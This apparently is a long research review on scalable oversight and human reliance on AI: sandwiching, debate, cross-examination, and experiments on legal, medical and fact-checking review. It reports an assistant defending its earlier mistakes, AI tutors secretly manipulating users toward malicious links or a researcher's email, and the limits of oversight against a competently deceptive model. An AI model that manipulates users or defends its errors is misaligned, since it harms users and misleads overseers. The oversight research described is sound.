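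Detection didn't improve for the chain of title, where each group caught three of six defects. A reviewer checking this requirement has to work out whether a series of sales connects the original lender to the company now suing. A quotation can show that one sale took place without showing that the next seller owned the debt. Six defects are too few to rule out a real improvement or decline.

The numbers are also small for the defects that should stop a judgment entirely. Unaided students caught 8 of 11, and students with the assistant caught 9. Some reviews covered the same case, so these figures may come from fewer than 11 different faulty cases.

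### The students compared with the assistant alone

Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant's recommendations were correct about 93% of the time, and the students who used it scored about one percentage point higher. They did better than the assistant on six requirements, by one to three points each, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant. The students at least matched the assistant's accuracy, whereas the used-car buyers in the earlier experiment would have done better by accepting all of their AI's advice.

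The exception was matching claims, on which the assistant alone scored 93% and the students with its help scored 91%. The assistant seemed to help the students catch more defects on this requirement than on any other, but they would have made fewer mistakes overall by accepting all its recommendations.

It's unclear what the students added elsewhere, because Worledge and colleagues report only accuracy for the assistant alone. Approving everything would score about 94%, so an assistant that missed many defects could still reach 93% if it raised few false alarms. The students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted a few where unaided students had reached the right answer.

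A court attorney might gain more or less from the assistant than these students did. Attorneys who have handled hundreds of cases probably know where the relevant pages are, so the assistant would save them less time. But an attorney with only four minutes may miss defects that the unaided students had time to find. Less time would also make it harder to check the quotations. The students used the assistant for one session, and reviewers may come to trust it too much or too little over several months. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

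### Planted errors in Chinese criminal judgments

In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find errors in judgments that a court had already issued. They collected 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments and altered the charge, the prison term or the fine in some of them. Many of the changes introduced misapplied rules, such as a sentence above the legal limit or one that ignored a mitigating fact.

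In one case, a man took a deposit for land he had no right to sell and borrowed money from other people. The court convicted him of contract fraud, but the altered judgment changes this to ordinary fraud and raises the fine from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan. Ordinary fraud sounds like a fair description of what he did, so a reader has to know how the two crimes differ to find the error.

Li and colleagues conclude that people performed much better than current models. Their comparison on 150 judgments supports this for naming and correcting the errors, but does not clearly support it for finding them.

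| Task | People | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether the judgment has an error | 49.50 | 48.46 |
| Naming the type of error | 100.00 | 92.03 |
| Correcting the error | 70.10 | 53.81 |

The detection scores look terrible, especially as the same model scored 88.03 on the full set. They may come from the measure, macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for faulty judgments with the F1 score for sound ones. If all 150 judgments were faulty, the score for sound ones would be zero and the average couldn't exceed 50. With a detection rate of *d*, it would be:

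macro-F1 = *d* / (1 + *d*)

On that assumption, the people caught about 98% of the errors and Qwen3-Max caught about 94%. Li and colleagues don't confirm that the sample contained only faulty judgments, but that would explain the low scores. It would also mean that the test didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored best.

The people who took the test may not have been experts either. Three graduate students, all co-authors of the paper, prepared the altered judgments after a procurator (a state prosecutor) had explained the common types of error. Li and colleagues call the test-takers "annotators" but don't say whether they were the same students. If they were, they already knew what kinds of errors to look for, which would give them a considerable advantage over a judge reviewing an unfamiliar file.

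Qwen3-Max became slightly less accurate at detecting errors, falling from 97.1% to 95.8%, when the researchers added the text of the relevant laws to a version that already contained the court's original reasoning. They suggest the extra text acted as noise. Supplying the rule covers the first of the four steps, but the model still has to pick out the provision that matters.

### An AI grader at the Polish appeal board

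*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI reviewer with experienced lawyers on the same legal texts. Three AI models took the entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on an invented case. The official examining committee marked the models' drafts, and so did another model, GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

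| Draft written by | Committee's total (of 100) | AI grader's total (of 100) | Committee, use of legal provisions | AI grader, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee scored all three drafts below the 50 points needed to pass, while the AI grader passed them comfortably. In the drafts, the committee found articles of law that don't exist and real ones applied to the wrong issue. One draft confused a restriction on adding documents to a bid with the question of whether the bid met the contract's terms. The AI grader gave all three drafts the same high mark for their use of the law.

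The AI grader and the committee were much closer on language, for which the grader gave each draft 8 points out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. According to Karp and colleagues, the drafts at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, whose members found the faults when they read more closely. The AI grader had the correct analysis to compare with each draft, so it seems to have failed less because it lacked the rule than because it didn't notice where a draft departed from it.

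The study covered one case with three drafts, and all of the models were from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may grade much better. The committee's marks are also open to question. Karp and colleagues report that it faulted Claude's draft for having one judge instead of three, but GPT-4.1's draft for having several when the case required one. The AI grader also worked alone, so the study can't show whether examiners would have marked better or worse with its help.

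The models were far better at checking formal facts. In a separate test on 101 past appeals, GPT-4.1 correctly answered an average of 98.6% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. This is like finding a payment date in a debt file. Deciding which provision governs a dispute is harder, and the Los Angeles trial hardly tested it.

### Missing authorities and missing exceptions

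A clerk can search a legal database for a cited case and find within a minute that it doesn't exist. But if a brief leaves out a decision that defeats its argument, she has no name to search for. Even if she researches the question again and finds no such decision, there may still be one.

Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings can omit binding decisions by the state's own appeal courts. Such a filing may still cite only real cases and quote them accurately. The same could be true of a brief that states a general rule correctly but leaves out an exception that covers the client.

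Some errors of commission are also hard to find. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which AI systems checked legal briefs with planted citation errors. The systems reliably found invented cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. To find a misrepresentation, a reviewer has to read and understand the cited decision. The system with the highest detection rate found 83% of the errors, but more than half of its flags were false alarms.

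In the study of altered Chinese judgments, Qwen3-Max correctly classified 97.1% of judgments as faulty or sound when it was given altered verdicts with the original, sound reasoning. This fell to 94.6% when the researchers altered the reasoning to fit the verdict. A contradiction within the text seems to make an error easier to spot, and an omission often removes the contradiction. Where the court's sentence ignored a mitigating fact, the researchers also deleted that fact from the court's reasoning, so the reader had to find it in the description of the case.

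AI models can list what a text omits when they have a complete source to compare it with. The model that Saunders and colleagues trained to critique summaries often listed omissions, because the original story contained everything the summary might have left out. Legal arguments rarely have such a source, and Mishra and colleagues found that AI evaluators of legal reasoning struggled to judge whether the stated premises were enough to support a conclusion.

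A checklist solves part of this problem by prompting reviewers to look for things they might not notice are missing. The law students didn't have to think of checking each file for a sworn declaration, because the question was on their screen. Likewise, a hospital form with a field for the latest eGFR would stop the care plan for the woman with a value of 26. But it would pass a patient with an eGFR of 52 who is having a scan with contrast dye the next morning, unless it also included a question about scans.

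## Can AI assistance bring lay raters up to expert level?

The law students in the Los Angeles trial had some legal training, and the court had already decided which seven requirements to check. A ward clerk who asks a chatbot whether a care plan is safe has neither advantage. In most experiments, AI help has raised lay raters' scores largely by giving them correct answers to adopt. It has done much less to help them notice when the AI is wrong.

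Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these effects, as it did for the used-car buyers in the earlier experiment. If an AI is as accurate as an expert, a lay rater who copies all its answers will score as well as an expert without catching any of the AI's errors.

### An AI between lay raters and experts

Researchers study this problem with a design called *sandwiching*. They choose a task on which an AI model does better than typical lay people but worse than experts, so that its ability lies between theirs. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and a full experiment has three stages:

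1. Lay participants question, instruct or retrain the model until they are satisfied with its answers. They may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
2. Experts mark the result, which reveals mistakes that the participants had no direct way to see.
3. The researchers change the method of working with the model and try again.

Cotra gave the example of testing whether people with no clinical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. If a method passed this kind of test on many tasks, people would have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert could mark.

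Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model, an early Anthropic assistant, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used MMLU, which has exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has reading questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

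People who chatted with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The experiment had only five people on each task, and each person answered 100 questions. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also outperformed the model. Bowman and colleagues left these two people out of the results. This is defensible because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but each result therefore comes from only four people.

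### Answering what you know and copying the rest

A lay rater can outperform both herself and the AI without judging any of the AI's answers. She only has to answer the questions she knows and copy the AI on the others. If she knows a share *k* of the answers, and the AI's accuracy *p* is the same on the questions she knows as on the rest, then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*

gain over the AI alone = *k* × (1 − *p*)

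A lay rater who knows 40% of the answers and accepts the AI's answer on the rest scores 85% if the AI is right 75% of the time, ten points more than the AI alone. The gain comes only from errors she already knew enough to correct, and it shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same knowledge adds two points.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and suggests that this strategy explains part of the MMLU result. Participants who reached the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If long cross-examination exposed the model's errors, one might expect the participants who reached the right answer to have sent more messages.

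The pattern isn't conclusive, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often however well they asked. It also didn't appear on the QuALITY questions. Participants couldn't have known those answers in advance, so their gain must have come from something other than prior knowledge, perhaps from combining what they had skimmed with what the model found.

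### Cross-examining a fallible assistant

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that lay people were unlikely to be able to answer. They recruited 192 people online, and everyone answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, which answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that it was usually right but not which answers were wrong, and they were told not to look anything up elsewhere.

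For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, chatted with the assistant, and then gave a final estimate. The whole process took about seven minutes per question. The instructions suggested asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation occasionally, because the assistant tended to defend its earlier mistakes. Before chatting, half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

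| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants unaided | 55% |
| Participants after chatting with the assistant | 71% |
| – without the two arguments | 69% |
| – with the two arguments | 73% |
| Assistant alone | 75% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the participants knew very little about these questions at the start. The assistant clearly raised their scores. But they would have scored four points higher by accepting its direct answer every time, a statistically significant difference.

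The participants' success at catching errors can be worked out from the design. Each person had one question that the assistant got wrong, which makes 192 chances to catch an error. They gave the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the assistant was right:

0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 38% = 71%

Tossing a coin would have caught half of the errors. On average, the chats raised the odds that participants gave to the assistant's answer even when it was wrong, by about 2.2-fold, compared with about 4.5-fold when it was right. Someone who initially gave the assistant's answer a 50% chance of being correct would have moved to about 69% when it was wrong and 82% when it was right.

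Only 40 of the 72 successes were real catches, in which the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from separate pieces of information. Questioning the assistant led to a real catch, then, in about 21% of the 192 cases. In another 20 successes, the assistant itself supported the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. The other 12 had various explanations, such as participants who learned nothing useful or who seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

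A clerk could catch the metformin error in the same way. If the assistant defends the care plan, she can start a new conversation and, without mentioning the plan, ask at what eGFR a patient must stop taking metformin. A correct reply would contradict the plan. But she has to suspect that the eGFR matters, which lay raters seem to find hardest. The method also works only if the assistant contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

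Recchia and colleagues also tested whether an AI could learn from the participants' questioning. GPT-3.5 imitated each person's approach on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. Half the participants knew they would earn £6 if imitating them raised this score by ten percentage points, but the offer made no difference to their own answers. Nobody earned the bonus, though imitating one participant raised the score to 84.9%. That person had held unusually long conversations, which the researchers think mainly gave the model more chances to correct itself.

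### Hearing both sides

Participants who read the two prepared arguments did not gain significantly more accuracy overall than those who didn't. They did better on the questions that the assistant got wrong, although this finding comes from an unplanned exploratory analysis. They were also warier of the assistant in general, which is a drawback when it is right three times in four, and their final probabilities matched the outcomes less well.

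Reading one argument for each answer is a very short form of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gains for human judges. The questions, taken from QuALITY, were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for three rounds, in at most 150 words at a time. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The judge saw the arguments and quotations but not the story.

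Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate. The researchers had kept these judges on after a trial phase because they tended to agree with others and explained their decisions well.

These judges were lay raters only because they couldn't see the story. They could understand any passage quoted to them, so an accurate quotation supplied much of what they lacked. An accurate quotation of "eGFR 26" would help a ward clerk much less. In a debate, the system arguing against the care plan would have a reason to quote the label's ban on metformin below an eGFR of 30. Its opponent could quote the same label to show that some patients with reduced kidney function may continue taking it. Both quotations would be genuine, and the clerk would have to work out which one applies to this patient.

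The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because Khan and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. An ordinary assistant argues for its own best answer. A language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of such questions correctly, so the human judges would probably have done at least as well by copying it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method like debate had helped human judges more than a frontier model that gave its own answer and reasons.

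Debate may still have an advantage if AI systems become more persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because debaters improved more when they were defending the right answer. Making a lone adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate. If human judges respond in the same way, adding an opposing debater matters most when the first AI is very persuasive.

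### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study could not check the assistant's claims against other sources. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people time, better pay and access to the web. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Few participants had worked or trained in law or medicine.

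Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read an answer and its reasoning from an early version of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, raters had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both words. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

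| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web research only | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web research | 73% | 6 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

Web research worked much better here than it did for the skilled non-experts in GPQA, but these questions weren't selected to be hard for such people. The AI's answer barely raised the average.

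Seeing GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. Two of the ten people without AI scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. Someone who always copied GPT-4 would score 75%, and the narrow spread of scores among the people who saw its answers suggests that many mostly followed them. This is tentative, because ten people are very few and they weren't assigned to their group at random.

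Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This included participants who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that participants found support for one of the claims in GPT-4's reasoning and took it as support for the conclusion.

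This would be a particular problem with misapplied rules, because the claims that accompany them are often true. A clerk could confirm every reason given for the metformin plan, and grow more confident each time, without looking at the blood test results.

GPT-4's research questions could in principle have directed people to the decisive point, but most were not good enough. Experts reviewed the 72 questions that went with GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and judged only 28 likely to lead a lay person in a helpful direction, although each wrong answer had at least one that was.

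Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with research questions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, after the researchers had started paying for correct answers and changed the instructions. Poor leads may have used up time that people would otherwise have spent on their own ideas.

### When the AI is unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found that lay raters did little to correct AI errors. It extended earlier work on fact-checking by Jain and colleagues to a much wider range of tasks, using 1,886 items from nine existing tests. These covered science, factual questions, long texts and AI systems that deceive their users. More than 420 lay people took part, with three to five answering each item. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times,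 and the study used its most common answer.

Xu and colleagues dropped one of the nine tests from their main comparison because the AI got almost everything right. On the other eight, the AI scored 68.9% and the lay raters' majority answer scored 49.9%. These "unassisted" raters saw no output from GPT-5-mini, but they could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

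The AI was wrong and the majority of lay raters right in only 8.9% of cases. Even a perfect choice between their answers would therefore score only about 78%, the AI's 68.9% plus that 8.9%. Xu and colleagues chose between the two by how confident each side was and reached 69.3%, because the AI's confidence wasn't a reliable enough guide to its errors.

They then selected the items on which the AI was least confident within each test, since people's help would be most useful there. On 122 of these, new groups of lay raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people who had answered without the suggestions and 37.7% for the AI alone.

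| | Items | Without suggestions | With two suggestions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

The overall gain is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of items:

(46 × 17.4 + 76 × 5.3) / 122 = 9.9

Two-thirds of the gain came from the 38% of items that the AI got right. The gain on the other items was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7 points), so the suggestions may have helped people correct the AI's errors a little, or not at all.

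People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, 22% of those who adopted a suggestion still gave the right answer, presumably because it was the AI's second choice. Those who rejected the AI's suggestions were right only 29% of the time.

That last figure depends heavily on what was measured. Xu and colleagues asked people for the right answer, whereas a reviewer often only has to say that something looks wrong. If rejecting a suggestion counts as a flag, these lay raters had a detection rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 23%. They were better at doubting the AI than at correcting it, and on a ward a well-founded doubt may be enough, because the clerk can pass the plan to a pharmacist.

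Xu and colleagues tested no experts, and they note that the results could be very different with people who know the field. The nearest comparison is on GPQA Diamond, one of the nine tests, where individual lay raters answered 38% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 68%. GPQA's own experts had scored 65% on the wider set of questions. A lay rater could therefore get close to an expert's score by copying a small model, but she would have no way of telling which third of its answers were wrong.

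Lay raters came closest to the AI on conversations in which an AI tutor might be secretly manipulating its user. Their majority answer was right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the AI, but the two made different errors. The raters noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study material. Judging manipulation draws on everyday experience, and lay raters have as much of that as anyone.

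Another form of help almost eliminated this strength. The AI divided each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a lay rater, and combined all the answers into one. The samples were small. On 20 factual questions that required several separate searches, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 45% to 55%. On 12 GPQA questions, it fell from 50% to 8%. The worst result was on 17 conversations that might involve deception, where unaided majorities had been right nine times and majorities using the divided questions were never right.

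In one of these conversations, an AI tutor discussing gardening was trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the item into ten questions about subjects such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The metformin plan, divided the same way, might become questions about whether the patient has diabetes and whether the dose is below the daily maximum. The clerk could answer both correctly without learning that the patient's kidneys were failing.

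## When does AI help pull reviewers towards a wrong answer, and what reduces the pull?

An AI system can mislead a reviewer by leaving out the decisive question, as it did with the gardening tutor, or by giving a wrong verdict. Suppose it marks the medication list in the care plan as "satisfied", although the woman's eGFR is 26. A pharmacist who would have struck out the metformin on his own may over-rely on the AI and accept its verdict.

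Two other failures are easier to overlook. If the AI comments only on the patient's blood pressure tablets, the pharmacist may check those lines and not check the metformin. Or he may doubt the AI's verdict but sign the plan anyway. Hiding the verdict might help a pharmacist who would have accepted it, but not one who keeps his doubts to himself.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a score for each mammogram. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for diagnosis, the experiment first built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

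| | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the least experienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

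Both groups also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. A reader who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. If the rates in the table hold for those 40, the most experienced readers scored about 71% and the least experienced about 62%, so the beginners would have done better by copying.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with working alone, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Some readers would have made mistakes anyway. But radiologists who score around 80% with correct suggestions are unlikely to score 20% unaided on similar images, so the wrong suggestions probably caused much of the drop.

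AI support can improve results overall even if its wrong suggestions pull reviewers strongly. Sánchez also describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Reading with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. An AI that is seldom wrong has few chances to mislead reviewers, whereas Dratsch and colleagues made the AI's suggestions wrong 30% of the time. MASAI also didn't test the effect of suggestions alone, since AI support cut the amount of reading by 44%.

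### Would the reviewers have been wrong anyway?

One way to measure the AI's pull is to record what it would have suggested to people who never see its suggestions. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did this with 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the others, it generated diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

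When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. On these figures, about seven in ten of the matching diagnoses would have happened without the AI, because the symptoms led doctors and the software to the same mistake. The 17-percentage-point difference may be the AI's pull, but it was not statistically significant.

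The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the assistant because the cases were unusually hard and the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell well below its baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong. The article also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

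Training in AI use doesn't appear to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues compared trained physicians who had access to faulty AI advice with others who had access to error-free advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names the model as ChatGPT-4o. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, but according to Sánchez the errors still misled them.

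Both groups in that trial had AI advice, so the gap between them may reflect a benefit from correct advice as well as harm from faulty advice.

### Looking only where the AI points

A list of possible faults can mislead a reviewer even if every item on it is correct. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues ran an experiment with 29 software developers. Some reviews started from scratch, and others from a ready-made review. In one version, ChatGPT had written the starting review, and the developers could delete, reword or add comments.

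Developers who were given a ready-made ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so this figure alone doesn't show over-reliance. It is more worrying that these developers mostly examined the places the review mentioned. They found no more high-severity issues than developers who worked alone, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

If ChatGPT pointed out any serious faults that unaided developers would have missed, the assisted developers must, on average, have missed others that they would have found alone. The contractors who used CriticGPT also tended to work from its list.

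How much a narrowed search costs depends on how complete the AI's list is. In a made-up example, a program has ten faults and a reviewer working alone finds five. With AI help, she confirms 90% of the faults on the AI's list and finds some share *s* of the rest:

faults found = 0.9 × (faults on the list) + *s* × (faults not on the list)

A short list that looks thorough is the most dangerous kind, because the fewer of the ten the AI lists, the more of the rest the reviewer has to find to match her unaided score. She needs to find only 10% of the rest if the AI lists five, a third if it lists three, and about 46%, almost her unaided rate, if it lists one.

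Something similar may happen with medical images. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer. Perhaps they assumed there was nothing to find in an unmarked image, although we can't tell from the drop alone where they looked.

### Doubts that never reach the record

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could tell when an AI judge was wrong about teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, producing 26 usable planted errors.

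If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught large errors more often than small ones, flagging 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

The AI's unaltered scores differed from the reference answer by more than a point in 6 of 86 cases. If errors were that rare and the experts' flagging rates stayed the same, about 25% of their flags would be correct.

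Noticing an error rarely led the experts to change their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without acting on it.

That is less of a failure in this task than it sounds. An expert who has scored a video's pacing at 4, sees the AI give it 2, disagrees and keeps her 4 has done the right thing, unless her score was wrong to begin with. But if the system stores only final scores, its developers will never learn that she thought the AI was wrong.

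In a hospital, by contrast, the pharmacist has no earlier score of his own to replace the plan. If he doubts the metformin entry and says nothing, the patient goes home with the tablets.

Reviewers who are reluctant to revise their judgments can also keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in prophase I, although cells copy their DNA before division starts. The AI judge pointed out the error. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Their expertise was in teaching, so on this point they were closer to lay raters, and deferring to the AI would have been sensible.

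### Explanations that come with a diagnosis

Explanations from the AI might reduce over-reliance by helping reviewers find its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

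| Format | AI alone | Gain over unaided radiologists | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct as well as the diagnosis.

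Spitzer and colleagues argue that visible reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the AI. The last column supports this only when the reasoning format is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed the AI's mistakes about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning. Some of the reasoning format's advantage may also come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for this, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. However, this excluded many of the cases in which the formats could make a difference.

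The list worked badly when GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, even though doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Five named options may look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The cases themselves may also explain the result. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list but only four with step-by-step reasoning, and the extra cases may have been ones that radiologists tend to get wrong in the same way, as the Spanish doctors often did.

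All three groups would have scored higher by copying the AI. The most useful format here reduced that gap without closing it.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a different approach, showing people what the AI had found but hiding what it had concluded. Raters recruited online checked the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, such as the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers.

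The AI assistant worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for support or contradiction.
3. It selected short quotations as evidence, copied word for word.
4. It explained what the evidence implied for each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

Because the output had separate parts, the researchers could show some and hide others. They compared nine displays with unaided work, using a different group of people for each. The main results concern the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of them, so people had many errors to catch.

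| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The accuracy formula ties the columns together. With *p* at 0.605, the unaided group's accuracy is 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5, or about 67%. The same formula gives the 45% in the last row, which Jain and colleagues don't state as a number:

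(69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 = 45

Unlike the mammogram experiment, this one had an unaided group, so it can measure over-reliance. The full output raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain that was not statistically significant. The evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong.

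Both displays included the same kind of word-for-word quotations, with links to their sources, so citations under a verdict did not stop the verdict from misleading people. This matters for tools like the one that gave law students quotations with its recommendations.

Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict may be safer partly because the evidence can be sound when the verdict is wrong. An assistant might find the kidney warning on the metformin label and the patient's eGFR of 26, and still conclude that the dose is acceptable. A pharmacist who sees only the warning and the eGFR will probably reach the right answer. But if the assistant retrieves only the maximum daily dose, hiding its verdict won't help much, because the evidence is misleading too.

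### Less misleading also means less useful

When the AI is right, people benefit less from it if they see only the evidence. On sentences the AI got right, raters with the full output were correct 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for raters with the evidence alone. Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

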